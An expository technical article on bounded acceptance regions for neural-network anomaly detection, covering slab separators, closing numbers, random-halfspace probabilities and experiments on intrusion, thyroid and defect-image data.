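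Lau and colleagues prove that strict equality separators with label flipping have a VC dimension of 2n + 1, which is 5 in the plane. The five corners of a regular pentagon show why. However we divide them into two classes, one class has at most two corners, and some line passes through those and misses the others. Label flipping lets the separator put whichever class is smaller on the line. In n dimensions the smaller class of 2n + 1 points has at most n members, and n points always fit on a hyperplane. With six points in the plane, no three of them on one line, a split into three and three defeats the rule because neither class fits on a line. (Points that do share a line need a separate argument, which also ends in failure.)

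An anomaly detector cannot use this freedom. If it flipped the labels, it would accept everything outside the slab, which is almost the whole space. The normal class therefore has to lie on the hyperplane or inside the slab, even when it is the larger class. For the strict rule the gain then disappears. Four normal corners of a pentagon do not fit on one line, and the VC dimension falls to n + 1. (This counts the degenerate rule with all weights zero, which accepts every point.)

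Lau and colleagues apply the figure n + 1 to tolerant slabs as well, citing Flake's doctoral thesis, but in the plane it is too low. A slab can be wide or narrow, and slabs can pick out every subset of a regular pentagon's corners without label flipping:

- A thin slab picks out any one corner or any two.
- A wide slab picks out any three neighbouring corners, any four, or all five, because a straight line can cut these off from the rest.
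- The remaining subsets consist of one side of the pentagon and the corner opposite. A slab at right angles to that side, slightly wider than the side is long, contains these three corners and misses the other two.

Slabs cannot shatter any set of six points, so their VC dimension in the plane is exactly 5 without flipping. Lau and colleagues give an upper bound of 2n + 3 for slabs with flipping, but the proof relies on the n + 1 figure, so the bound would need a different proof.

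*The Capacity of a Bump* also suggests that slabs keep an advantage over halfspaces. Flake counted the ways one unit of each kind can divide p points in d dimensions into two classes. When p is much larger than d, a slab unit without flipping can produce about p/(2(d + 1)) times as many divisions as a halfspace unit. For 1,000 points in ten dimensions, that is about 45 times as many. The capacities of the two units become identical as d tends to infinity.

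More flexible classes of rules have a higher VC dimension, which weakens the guarantee that a rule will do as well on new data as on its training data. In the plane, at least, slabs restricted to the normal class weaken this guarantee somewhat compared with halfspaces, although Lau and colleagues argue that they fit anomaly detection better without weakening it. The guarantee also covers only new data from the training distribution, not kinds of anomaly that were absent from training. For those, the shape of the accepted region matters more.

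### Closing numbers

Lau and colleagues define the closing number of a family of separators as the smallest number of them whose intersection can have a finite, positive volume. Excluding zero volume rules out trivial cases such as two halfspaces that do not overlap. In n dimensions, the closing number is 1 for balls, n for slabs and n + 1 for halfspaces.

A ball is closed by definition, so one is enough.

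In n dimensions, n slabs are enough to close a region, because the conditions |x₁| ≤ ε, …, |xₙ| ≤ ε together describe a box. Fewer than n are never enough. The normal vectors w₁, …, w_k of k < n slabs span at most k dimensions, so some nonzero vector v is perpendicular to all of them. If the slabs all accept a point x, they also accept x + tv for every number t, because wᵢ·(x + tv) = wᵢ·x. The region therefore extends without limit along v.

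For halfspaces, n + 1 are enough because the conditions x₁ ≥ 0, …, xₙ ≥ 0 and x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ 1 describe a simplex, which is a triangle in the plane and a tetrahedron in three dimensions. Beise and colleagues give a short proof that n always fail. Suppose the point x satisfies wᵢ·x < bᵢ for n halfspaces. If their normals are linearly independent, the n hyperplanes meet at a single corner p, where wᵢ·p = bᵢ. Moving from x directly away from p gives

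wᵢ·(x + t(x − p)) = wᵢ·x + t(wᵢ·x − bᵢ).

The bracket is negative, so every condition holds by a larger margin as t grows, and the region is open. If the normals are not independent, some vector is perpendicular to all of them, and the argument for slabs applies.

How often the minimum number works matters more than the difference between n slabs and n + 1 halfspaces. With n slabs, the region is closed whenever the n normals are linearly independent, meaning that the matrix W with the normals as its rows has a nonzero determinant. Matrices with a determinant of zero have zero volume in the space of n × n matrices, so almost every choice of weights gives a closed region. The region's volume is (2ε)ⁿ/|det W|.

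In the example of the first section, the slabs |x₁ + x₂ − 6| ≤ 1 and |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 1 enclose a square around the centre of class B at (3, 3). The determinant is −2, so the area is 4/2 = 2. If the second slab were almost parallel to the first, with weights (1, 1.01) instead of (1, −1) and still centred on (3, 3), the determinant would be 0.01 and the area 400. The resulting parallelogram would extend more than 280 units from its centre in both directions. It would be closed but would still accept inputs very far from the data. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that closing numbers concern only whether the volume is finite and have no direct connection with how small it is.

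### How often halfspaces close by chance

Whether halfspaces enclose a region depends on the directions of their normals. We can write each halfspace as wᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, where the normal wᵢ points out of the halfspace. If the halfspaces share a point, their intersection is open exactly when some direction v satisfies wᵢ·v ≤ 0 for all i, because moving from that point along v never violates an inequality.

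No such direction exists if the normals positively span the space, which means that every vector is a sum of normals with nonnegative coefficients. An escape direction v could then be written as v = Σ cᵢwᵢ with every cᵢ ≥ 0, so v·v = Σ cᵢ(wᵢ·v) ≤ 0, which is impossible for a nonzero vector. If the normals do not positively span the space, they all lie on or to one side of some hyperplane through the origin, and the vector perpendicular to it that points to the other side is an escape direction.

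In n dimensions, n + 1 halfspaces can close a region only if their normals form a simplex with the origin in its interior. Lau and colleagues require only that the simplex have volume, which is not enough. For example, the normals (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) form a triangle with area 0.5, but the region x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 extends without limit towards the lower left. Changing the third normal to (−1, −1) puts the origin inside the triangle and closes the region.

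In n dimensions, n + 1 random normals positively span the space with probability 2^(−n), provided they are in general position and each is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. That is 1/4 in the plane and 1/1024 in ten dimensions. Such vectors satisfy a single linear relation, c₁w₁ + … + cₙ₊₁wₙ₊₁ = 0, in which no coefficient is zero, and they positively span the space exactly when all the coefficients have the same sign. The signs behave like n + 1 tosses of a fair coin, so they all match with probability 2/2^(n+1) = 2^(−n).

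This is a special case of Wendel's theorem. As *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) presents it, the probability that N random vectors in n dimensions fail to positively span the space equals the probability of at most n − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The method of reversing signs is Wendel's, and *From bocce to positivity* (2014) explains it accessibly. The table shows the probability of success.

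| Dimensions n | n + 1 halfspaces | 1.5n halfspaces | 2n halfspaces | 3n halfspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^(−31) | 0.00002 | 0.5 | above 0.9999 |

An even chance always takes exactly 2n vectors, as *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) points out. The change from almost certain failure to almost certain success becomes more abrupt as n grows. According to *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023), it happens when N/n is within 1/√n of 2, up to a constant factor. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, a layer with random weights would need 1,568 halfspace units for an even chance, while 784 slab units would almost surely be enough.

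*Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) gives a version of the theorem that excludes degenerate arrangements and otherwise assumes only that reversing any of the vectors leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The usual random starting weights of a network meet this condition. Asymmetric distributions can't raise the chance of a closed region above Wendel's figure, provided the vectors are drawn independently from one distribution with a density. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* credits this result to Wagner and Welzl.

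The halfspaces must also have a point in common. Shonkwiler, in *Separating the Vertices of N-Cubes by Hyperplanes*, notes that three lines in the plane generally create seven cells, although there are eight ways to choose a side of each line. One cell is a triangle and six are unbounded. The eighth combination is empty because it takes the outer side of every edge of the triangle. The normals positively span the plane for the triangle and the empty combination, which is two of the eight and agrees with Wendel's 1/4. However, only the triangle is a closed region, so a combination chosen at random gives one with probability 1/8. The probability is 1/4 if all three halfspaces are known to contain a common point, such as the centre of the normal class.

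Training changes the odds that a region closes, because trained weights are neither independent nor random. If the training set contains anomalies on every side of the normal class, training encourages boundaries on every side. If all the known anomalies lie in one direction, a single halfspace can separate them perfectly, and training does not encourage a boundary on the far side. A slab has two parallel boundaries, so it adds the far one automatically.

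### From intersections to sums

Lau and colleagues propose the closing number as a guide to how many units each layer needs. Part of this advice applies to any network whose first-layer units all compute weighted sums of the n inputs. If there are fewer than n of these units, some direction v is perpendicular to all their weight vectors. The layer's output is then the same at x and at x + tv, so later layers cannot distinguish the two inputs. With 784 pixels and 100 first-layer units, there are at least 684 independent such directions. This argument does not apply to RBF units because they respond to distance from a centre.

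Having enough units does not guarantee a closed region, however, because the next unit in a network applies a threshold or another activation to a weighted sum of their outputs rather than intersecting their regions.

Take two perpendicular bumps in the plane, each with a height of 1, and accept an input when

exp(−x₁²/2) + exp(−x₂²/2) ≥ T.

If T = 1.2, neither bump can reach the threshold alone, so each has to contribute at least 0.2. This requires |x₁| and |x₂| to be at most 1.79, so the region is closed. If T = 0.8, one bump is enough. At (1000, 0), the first bump is almost 0 and the second is 1, so the unit accepts the point. The region is an open cross, with four arms about 1.34 wide that extend to infinity along the axes. The two networks have the same hidden units and weights and differ only in T.

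With n bumps of height 1 in independent directions, the accepted region is closed only if the threshold exceeds n − 1. In ten dimensions, the threshold must be above 9, while the largest possible sum is 10. Nothing in particular about training favours a threshold in such a narrow range. Extra units widen the range. If every set of n weight vectors is linearly independent, at most n − 1 bumps can stay high as an input moves away in any one direction, however many bumps there are. In ten dimensions, forty such bumps with a common centre can reach a sum of 40, so any threshold between 9 and 40 closes the region.

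Multiplying the bumps would avoid the problem, but ordinary layers add them instead. In the plane, the product of the two bumps is exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2), which is an RBF unit, and the region where it exceeds a given positive threshold is either a disc or empty.

Sums of halfspace units can fail in the same way. Suppose three units each output 1 on the inner side of one edge of a triangle and 0 on the other side. A threshold of 2.5 on their sum accepts only the triangle, but a threshold of 1.5 also accepts the three unbounded cells across its edges. Sums can also accept regions that intersections cannot. Shonkwiler proves that a network with one hidden layer of such units can accept any region made from nested convex shapes by alternately removing and restoring them, such as a triangle with a hole in it.

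ReLUs can even close a region without a carefully chosen threshold, provided that they add up to a score for rejection. Take

s(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

and accept x when s(x) < 1. The accepted region is a hexagon with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1). Raising the threshold to 100 makes the hexagon a hundred times wider, and it remains closed. A ReLU has no maximum, so one badly violated condition is enough to push the sum past any threshold. This works because the three normals positively span the plane, which Wendel's theorem makes unlikely for a minimal set of random units. ReLUs therefore do not rule out closed regions, although they need a suitable arrangement to produce them.

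### From feature space to input space

A second problem arises when the closed region lies in a network's feature space, the space of its internal activations. A detector may draw a ball around the features of the training data, but the inputs that the network maps into that ball can still form an open region.

Suppose the feature layer applies a ReLU to each of two inputs, so that (x₁, x₂) becomes (max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂)), and the detector accepts features within 0.8 of (0.5, 0.5). Every point with two negative coordinates becomes (0, 0), which is inside this ball because its distance from the center is √0.5, or about 0.71. The detector therefore accepts the entire negative quadrant, including points as distant as (−1000, −1000).

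Shrinking the ball to a radius of 0.7 excludes the origin, so the detector rejects the negative quadrant. But it accepts (−1000, 0.5), whose feature vector (0, 0.5) is only 0.5 from the centre. The accepted region still extends without limit to the left and downwards. It closes only when the radius is below 0.5, because the ball then avoids both axes and each feature vector in it comes from exactly one input.

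With bump features, a ball in feature space can also correspond to an open region in input space. Two perpendicular bumps map an input at their common centre to the feature vector (1, 1), and an input far away along one axis to about (0, 1) or (1, 0). Those vectors are at a distance of about 1 from (1, 1), so a ball around (1, 1) gives a closed region in input space if its radius is 0.8, but an open one if its radius is 1.1.

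Closing numbers describe one layer at a time, so a region that is closed in the last layer's feature space may still be open in input space. To be closed in input space, the accepted region must stay clear of every feature vector that arbitrarily distant inputs can produce or approach. Any ball meets this requirement if the feature layer sends all distant inputs to distant features.

### What a network's width allows

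A sigmoid unit is a soft version of a halfspace because its output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. In *Are multilayer perceptrons adequate for pattern recognition and verification?*, Gori and Scarselli (1998) proved that if a network of sigmoid units has no more hidden units than inputs, the surfaces between its classes are open, so it cannot model data that form typical clusters.

A network with a single hidden layer accepts x when the sum of aᵢσ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) reaches a threshold, where σ is the sigmoid and aᵢ is the weight on hidden unit i. If the vectors wᵢ are linearly independent, some direction v makes wᵢ·v have the same sign as aᵢ for every unit. Moving along v from an accepted input raises every term, so the network accepts every point in that direction, however far away. If there are at most n vectors and they are dependent, some v is perpendicular to all of them, and moving along it leaves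 the output unchanged. The same argument works for ReLUs, because it requires only that the activation never falls as its input rises.

The theorem of Beise and colleagues, described in the first section, extends this to any number of layers. Their proof follows a piece of a decision region through the network. If the activations are strictly monotonic, the weights can be adjusted very slightly to make every layer before the last one reversible. In the last layer, with at most n classes, the region where one class's output exceeds all the others is an intersection of at most n − 1 halfspaces, so it is open. The reversible layers could not match a closed piece of the input region to this open intersection. For ReLUs, the proof also covers the case where some unit is off. Making that unit's input more negative changes nothing later in the network, so the region continues without limit in that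 direction.

The width in this theorem includes the output layer, so the number of classes also matters. In the plane, four classes are enough to close a region without any hidden layer. If the four logits are 1, x₁, x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, the first class has the largest logit where x₁ < 1, x₂ < 1 and x₁ + x₂ > −1, which is a triangle. Each of the other three classes contributes one halfspace, and the normals of these halfspaces positively span the plane.

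The theorem covers a fully connected MNIST classifier with 784 inputs, ten classes and hidden layers of 512 units. For images, the proof shows that each piece of a decision region reaches the edge of the box of permitted pixel values, so it contains an image with at least one pixel at its minimum or maximum. This is a weak restriction in practice, because ordinary digit images contain many completely black pixels.

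Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, proved the result again for ReLU networks with one output and then studied the next larger width. They divided the input space into the polytopes on which the network is affine and directed each edge toward increasing output. The pattern of these directions limits the number of bounded pieces. For almost all weights, each decision region of a network with a single hidden layer of n + 1 ReLUs has at most one bounded connected piece. The hexagon above is such a piece, made with three units in the plane. If normal data form two separate clusters, a network of this size cannot put a separate closed region around each. The result doesn't cover how often training produces even one closed region.

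With more hidden units than inputs, a sigmoid network can form closed surfaces, but Gori and Scarselli proved that deciding whether a given network does so is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. As the input moves far away in a direction v, each sigmoid in a one-hidden-layer network settles near 0 or 1 according to the sign of wᵢ·v. A direct check has to consider every combination of settled values that some direction can produce. There can be 524,288 combinations with 20 units and ten inputs, and about 6 × 10²⁹ with 100 units and 50 inputs. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a cleverer method may skip most of these combinations for a particular network.

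Testing along random rays takes less computation. It can reveal that a region is open by finding a distant accepted input, but finding none does not prove that the region is closed. For the open cross with T = 0.8, a random point at a distance of 1,000 from the centre falls in one of the arms only about once in 1,200 tries.

Gori and Scarselli concluded that multilayer perceptrons, the fully connected networks they studied, are "definitely not adequate" where rejection has to be reliable, and especially unsuitable for verification tasks such as checking whether a signature belongs to the person named. This is fair as a statement about guarantees, because a user generally cannot confirm that such a network's acceptance region is closed. It does not follow that every such network rejects badly, and the argument applies only to sigmoid units. If a system uses a single layer of n slabs and accepts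 only inputs that lie inside all of them, computing one determinant is enough to check that the region is closed. A ball in input space is always closed, so it needs no check.

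## Training a network with bump-shaped activations

A layer of n slabs encloses a region for almost any choice of weights, but the region is useful only if training places it around the normal data. A slab is harder to train than a halfspace because points a short distance from the slab contribute almost no gradient to move it.

### The gradient of a bump

With its centre written out, the Gaussian bump from the previous section is

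B(z) = exp(−(z − μ)² / 2σ²), where z = w·x + b.

Here μ is the centre and σ the width. Lau and colleagues fix μ at 0, and nothing is lost because the constant b can already shift the bump. The derivative is

B′(z) = −((z − μ)/σ²) × B(z).

| Distance from centre | Height of bump | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1σ | 0.61 | 0.61/σ |
| 2σ | 0.14 | 0.27/σ |
| 3σ | 0.011 | 0.033/σ |
| 5σ | 0.000004 | 0.00002/σ |

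Gradient descent changes a unit's weights in proportion to this gradient, so an example five widths from the centre has less than 1/30,000 of the effect of an otherwise similar example one width away. By contrast, a ReLU's gradient is 1 at any distance on its active side.

Lau and colleagues also describe a bump with longer tails, tanh(v/z²). Its top is flat, so inputs near the hyperplane incur almost no penalty. With v = 0.76, it is as wide at half its height as a Gaussian with σ = 1, but its gradient at z = 5 is about 650 times larger. They used only the Gaussian in their experiments.

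### Why not use balls?

An RBF unit closes a region by itself, but slabs are easier to train when there are many inputs. With 100 independent features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, two random examples are about 14 apart. If an RBF unit with a width of 1 is centred on one of them, its gradient at the other is below 10^(−40). A bump depends only on distance along a single direction. With a weight vector of length 1, the same two examples typically differ by about 1.4 in z, so a bump centred on one still has a gradient of about 0.5 at the other.

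According to Lau and colleagues, this compromise goes back to Hartman and Keeler (1991) and Flake (1993), who distinguished units by how much of the input space activates them. Sigmoids and ReLUs are global because they respond across a whole halfspace. RBF units are local, and bumps are semi-local because they are limited in only one direction. Hartman and Keeler found that local units can learn faster, but that networks of global units need exponentially fewer of them in high dimensions. Covering ten intervals on each of ten axes takes 10¹⁰ local units, one for every cell of the grid, but only 100 bumps, one for each interval on each axis.

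Flake's thesis included a hard-edged unit, which accepts x when (w·x + b)² < 1, and a smooth Gaussian version almost identical to the bump above. He reported that such units are sensitive to their starting weights. Vasconcelos, Fairhurst and Bisset (1995) studied how feedforward networks reject spurious patterns and observed that bump activations produced more closed decision regions.

The one-vs-set machine of Scheirer and colleagues also produces a slab, but in two steps. It trains a linear support vector machine to separate two classes, then adds a second hyperplane parallel to the first, on the far side of the positive class. Because the second step is a separate procedure, it can't pass gradients back to earlier layers. Lau and colleagues extend the one-vs-set idea by using a bump-shaped activation, which can pass gradients back.

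### Choosing the loss

In the output layer, the choice of loss can remove the vanishing gradient or make it worse. Suppose the output B should be 1 for normal examples and 0 for anomalies. For a normal example the squared error is (1 − B)², and its gradient disappears along with B′. The logistic loss is −ln B, which for a Gaussian bump centred at 0 equals z²/2σ². Its gradient is |z|/σ², which grows with distance. Five widths out, the squared error has a gradient of about 0.00004/σ and the logistic loss one of 5/σ. (Software that limits how close a probability can get to 0 removes this gradient beyond some distance.)

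For an anomaly, the two losses differ most near the hyperplane, the centre of the bump. At a tenth of a width from the hyperplane, the gradient is about 0.2/σ for the squared error and 20/σ for the logistic loss. The logistic loss pushes known anomalies away much harder, which helps if the labels are right. But if some supposed anomalies lie among the normal data, as happens with randomly generated ones, a few bad labels can move the hyperplane a long way. Lau and colleagues therefore prefer the logistic loss unless the classes overlap.

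None of this rescues hidden units, whose gradients still contain the factor B′ whatever the loss.

### Choosing the width and starting weights

The width σ determines which examples have a usable gradient at the start of training. It does not change what a unit can represent, because multiplying w, b and σ by the same number leaves B unchanged. Training can also narrow the slab by enlarging the weights, without changing σ.

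For an example at distance |z| from the centre, the gradient is largest when σ = |z|/√2. It is about 74 times smaller than this maximum when σ is ten times |z|, but about 4 × 10¹⁹ times smaller when σ is one tenth of |z|. Starting too wide is therefore much safer than starting too narrow, which is why Lau and colleagues recommend a fairly large σ. The drawback is that the slab is loose at first, and its scores may distinguish less clearly between inputs.

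A suitable σ also depends on the starting weights. With 100 standardised features and weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, z typically has a magnitude of about 10. A width of 10 suits these weights, but with a width of 0.5 most examples would have no measurable gradient. Glorot initialisation draws smaller weights for larger layers, which keeps the magnitude of z closer to 1 and allows narrower bumps. Batch normalisation just before the activation has a similar effect. Lau and colleagues used σ = 10 for single units with standard normal weights and σ = 0.5 for a small network with Glorot weights.

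Their tests with single units on two clusters suggest that width and loss should be chosen together. When the clusters overlapped moderately, squared error with σ = 10 and logistic loss with σ = 0.5 both gave an AUPR of 0.98, but logistic loss with σ = 10 gave 0.95. A very narrow bump (σ = 0.1) trained with squared error was unreliable even when the clusters were well separated, with an AUPR of 0.96 ± 0.08.

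Training can still start badly with a wide bump. In another test, the normal points lay exactly on a random hyperplane, which one unit can fit perfectly. Over 20 trials in five dimensions, the AUPR was 0.99 ± 0.06, compared with 0.90 for guessing. These figures are consistent with 19 perfect runs and one clear failure.

Training can also adjust σ. In the small networks that performed well, σ tended to grow in the first hidden layer and shrink in later ones, so the early units responded to a wider range of inputs and the later ones became more selective. But learning σ did not consistently raise the average AUPR.

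### Layer size and averaging

A first layer needs at least as many bump-shaped units as inputs to close a region. Extra units help, but they also make overfitting more likely. Lau and colleagues tried one and two hidden layers of 60 or 200 units on network traffic data, and found that the training loss kept falling after the validation loss had stopped. They chose a single layer of 60 units, although this was about half the number of inputs.

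Averaging the outputs of several networks is a simple protection against bad starting weights. On the toy problem described next, individual networks with bumps in all layers scored 0.99 ± 0.04 with two hidden layers and 0.95 ± 0.10 with three. The averaged output of 20 networks gave a perfect ranking in both cases, but required 20 times the computation of a single network.

### A test on rings

Lau and colleagues first compared activations on a two-dimensional problem. Normal points lay on a circle of radius 1. Anomalies lay on a circle of radius 2 in the 100-point training set and on a circle of radius 0.5 in the test set, so the detector was tested on an unfamiliar kind of anomaly. Each network had two hidden layers of five units, and the researchers trained each design 20 times, with new starting weights each time. The table gives the mean test AUPR. A random ranking would score 0.75.

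| Output unit | Leaky ReLU hidden units | Bump hidden units | RBF hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Equality (bump) | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| RBF | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The ordinary design, with leaky ReLUs and a halfspace output, did worse than chance. This is because all the known anomalies lay outside the normal circle, so a network could fit the training data by treating points farther from the origin as more anomalous. Such a network would rate the inner circle as more normal than the normal data. A support vector machine and a logistic regression, both with an RBF kernel, had an AUPR of 0.54. This is the lowest possible value for this mix of points and means that the ranking was completely reversed.

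The unseen anomalies lie inside the ring, so the experiment tests whether a detector fits the normal data tightly enough to leave a hole in the middle. It does not test inputs far from the data. It does not really test closure either, because a disc of radius 1.5 is a closed region that separates the training classes perfectly, yet it accepts every unseen anomaly. A bump at the output encourages the tighter fit because anomalies can fall on either side of its slab.

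A network with a perfect AUPR can also accept most anomalies if it accepts every input with an output above 0.5. In about half of the networks with RBF hidden units and an equality output, test anomalies lay more than eight times as far from the final hyperplane as normal points did. These networks separated the classes best and ranked them perfectly, but their output for most of the anomalies was still above 0.5.

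### Network intrusions

The NSL-KDD dataset contains records of normal network connections and several kinds of attack. Lau and colleagues trained detectors on normal traffic and denial-of-service (DoS) attacks, and tested them on DoS attacks plus three kinds absent from training: probes, privilege escalation and remote access. The AUPR of a random ranking equals the share of attacks in each test.

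| Detector | DoS (seen) | Probe | Privilege | Access | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.435 | 0.200 | 0.007 | 0.220 | 0.569 |
| Leaky ReLU network, halfspace output | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.016 | 0.180 | 0.877 |
| Bump network | 0.974 | 0.717 | 0.045 | 0.510 | 0.941 |
| RBF network | 0.356 | 0.213 | 0.010 | 0.228 | 0.406 |
| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | 0.959 | 0.787 | 0.037 | 0.524 | 0.948 |
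| One-class SVM | 0.779 | 0.827 | 0.405 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| Isolation forest, normal data only | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.039 | 0.438 | 0.957 |

The bump network was clearly the best of the three overall. Most of its advantage over the halfspace network on unseen attacks came from remote-access attacks, where the result also varied considerably between runs (± 0.113). It did slightly worse than the halfspace network on probes. The RBF network scored below chance, and its training had stalled at a loss far above that of the other networks. Its failure is evidence that ball-shaped regions are hard to train, but only weak evidence about how well they would reject attacks once trained.

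Older methods were at least as good as the bump network. A kernel support vector machine (SVM) matched it, and a one-class SVM, which fits a boundary around the data without using labels, was far better on privilege and access attacks. An isolation forest scores an input by how few random splits separate it from other examples. Trained only on normal traffic, with no DoS attacks, it had the highest overall score in the table. In their main comparison, Lau and colleagues instead use a forest trained on both normal and DoS traffic, which scored only 0.865.

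They also tested the one-vs-set machine, which scored a surprisingly high 0.503 on privilege escalation but only 0.717 on the familiar DoS attacks. They interpret this as a trade-off between seen and unseen attacks, but it is probably an artefact of the calculation. All five of the machine's scores equal (1 + c)/2, up to rounding, where c is the score of a random ranking. A detector that gives every input the same output gets exactly this value if the two ends of its precision–recall curve are joined with a straight line. When they replaced the machine's yes-or-no answer with a bump centred between its two hyperplanes, the overall score with an RBF kernel was 0.949, almost the same as the ordinary support vector machine's.

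The experiment provides little evidence about closed regions, because with 60 hidden units and about twice as many inputs, neither the halfspace network nor the bump network could have a closed acceptance region. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they chose a narrow layer to imitate the need to reduce dimensions in real data. The gain from bumps must have some other cause, such as a slab accepting a smaller share of space than a halfspace.

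### Thyroid records and photographs of defects

Only one of the experiments on real data used enough hidden units to close a region. It used 200 units on thyroid records with 21 features. The detectors were trained on normal patients and one abnormal diagnosis, hyperfunction, and then had to detect both hyperfunction and a diagnosis absent from training, subnormal function. On subnormal function, the bump network had an AUPR of 0.596, against 0.459 for the halfspace network and 0.082 for the RBF network. On hyperfunction, it scored 0.934, against 0.907 for the halfspace network. This is the clearest advantage for bumps on real data, although Lau and colleagues did not measure whether the trained regions were closed.

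The third dataset, MVTec, contains photographs of manufactured objects with and without defects. DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, converted each photograph into 1,024 features, and a single output unit learned from about 300 images per object. Training included one kind of defect for each object. The table shows the overall AUPR.

| Object | Halfspace | Equality (bump) |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 0.918 | 0.947 |
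| Hazelnut | 0.932 | 0.932 |
| Leather | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Pill | 0.917 | 0.933 |
| Wood | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| Zipper | 0.998 | 1.000 |

Lau and colleagues count equality separators as best on five of the six objects, but one of the five is a tie and two are wins by 0.002. For individual pill defects, the average results are more favourable but less stable. The score rose from 0.470 to 0.573 on imprint defects, and from 0.768 to 0.802 on contamination, with a standard deviation of 0.114 for the latter. A single slab is an open region, so closure cannot explain these gains either.

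### Bending a trained network into balls

If bounded units are hard to train from the start, a builder can train an ordinary network first and close its units gradually. Barbu and Mou (2021), in *The Compact Support Neural Network*, do this with a unit that changes from a ReLU into a ball as a parameter α rises from 0 to 1. Without its optional constant, the unit is

f(x) = max(0, α(R − ‖x‖² − ‖w‖²) + 2w·x).

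At α = 0 this is the ReLU max(0, 2w·x). At α = 1 it is max(0, R − ‖x − w‖²), which is positive only inside a ball of radius √R around w. For any α in between, the output is positive only in a ball with centre w/α and squared radius R + ‖w‖²(1/α² − 1). So when α > 0 the unit has compact support, meaning its output is exactly zero outside a bounded region. The table shows one unit in the plane, with w = (0, 2) and R = 1.

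| α | Centre | Radius | Extent along the x₂ axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | infinite | 0 to infinity |
| 0.1 | (0, 20) | 19.9 | 0.08 to 39.9 |
| 0.5 | (0, 4) | 3.6 | 0.39 to 7.6 |
| 0.8 | (0, 2.5) | 1.8 | 0.70 to 4.3 |
| 1 | (0, 2) | 1 | 1 to 3 |

The near edge hardly moves at first, so the unit keeps most of what it learned as a ReLU while its far edge comes in from infinity. Starting at α = 1 would be much harder. An example outside the ball gives no gradient at all, where a Gaussian would at least give a tiny one. Inside the ball the gradient grows towards the edge, where its length is 2√(α²R + ‖w‖²(1 − α²)). (The published bound lacks the factor of 2, which the derivative of a square requires.)

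The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network, then freeze everything before its last hidden layer.
2. Standardise the frozen features so that training examples have a length of about 1, which makes one starting radius suitable for any number of features.
3. Retrain the last two layers while raising α slightly after each pass through the data, and stop at the largest α that still gives an acceptable validation error.
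4. Optionally, train the whole network together for a few more passes.

The output layer has no added constant, so when every compact unit outputs zero, all the logits are zero and the softmax gives each class the same probability. The largest logit serves as the familiarity score.

Barbu and Mou used a small convolutional network for MNIST and an 18-layer residual network, ResNet-18, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In each case, they measured AUROC on three other image datasets. Each table cell gives the classification error on familiar images, followed by the mean AUROC.

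| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.53%, 0.989 | 5.99%, 0.865 | 26.18%, 0.766 |
| RBF layer trained directly | 0.65%, 0.961 | 18.40%, 0.777 | 50.23%, 0.671 |
| Compact units, last layers retrained | 0.52%, 0.996 | 7.28%, 0.874 | 30.89%, 0.804 |
| Compact units, whole network retrained | 0.50%, 0.996 | 6.18%, 0.879 | 24.46%, 0.805 |
| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 0.50%, 0.990 | 4.83%, 0.890 | 22.43%, 0.804 |

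The difference between the compact and RBF networks supports the gradual method. On CIFAR-100, the network with a directly trained RBF layer misclassified half the familiar images, while the fully retrained compact network misclassified about a quarter. The compact network improved more modestly on an ordinary network at rejecting unfamiliar images. On the two CIFAR datasets, an ensemble of five networks did about as well or better, though it took roughly four times as long to train. Barbu and Mou chose α for each dataset using the test error, which probably makes their figures a little optimistic.

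On high-dimensional data, errors eventually rose as α approached 1. Barbu and Mou attribute this to the large distances between examples, which leave every centre far from most of the data. Anyone training such a network therefore has to give up some tightness to keep it accurate.

The compact units bound the region only in feature space, and Barbu and Mou acknowledge that confident errors remain possible in image space. Their test images were ordinary photographs, letters and clothing, so the results don't show what happens far from the training data. If the features keep growing along a ray in image space, they eventually leave every ball and confidence falls to its minimum, whereas an ordinary network's confidence would approach 1. If the features stop changing along the ray, the region can remain open, as in the earlier example of a ball in feature space.

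### Adding bounds after training

A still simpler approach is to train the model as usual and add the bounds afterwards. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) does this with a decision tree that has soft thresholds. Each node tests one feature, and an input activates a leaf to the degree that it satisfies the tests on the path to that leaf. Without bounds, a temperature of 3,000 satisfies the test "temperature above 30" as fully as a temperature of 35 does.

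Their gate multiplies each test by a factor that is 1 within the range of values that reached the node in training. On each side of that range, the factor falls to zero over a margin as wide as the range itself. If the training values ran from 2 to 10, the factor is 1 between 2 and 10 and zero below −6 and above 18. The gate acts only when the tree is in use, so they could switch it on and off for the same trained tree.

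On 30 tables of familiar data, the gate changed mean accuracy from 82.00% to 81.99%. On seven datasets with inputs shifted outside the training range, it raised the AUROC of total leaf activation from 47.03% to 99.29%, and that of the tree's own measure of ignorance from 23.19% to 98.62%. Because 23.19% is far below 50%, it shows that the ungated tree was more certain about the shifted inputs than about familiar ones. This is expected, since a distant input is far from every soft threshold.

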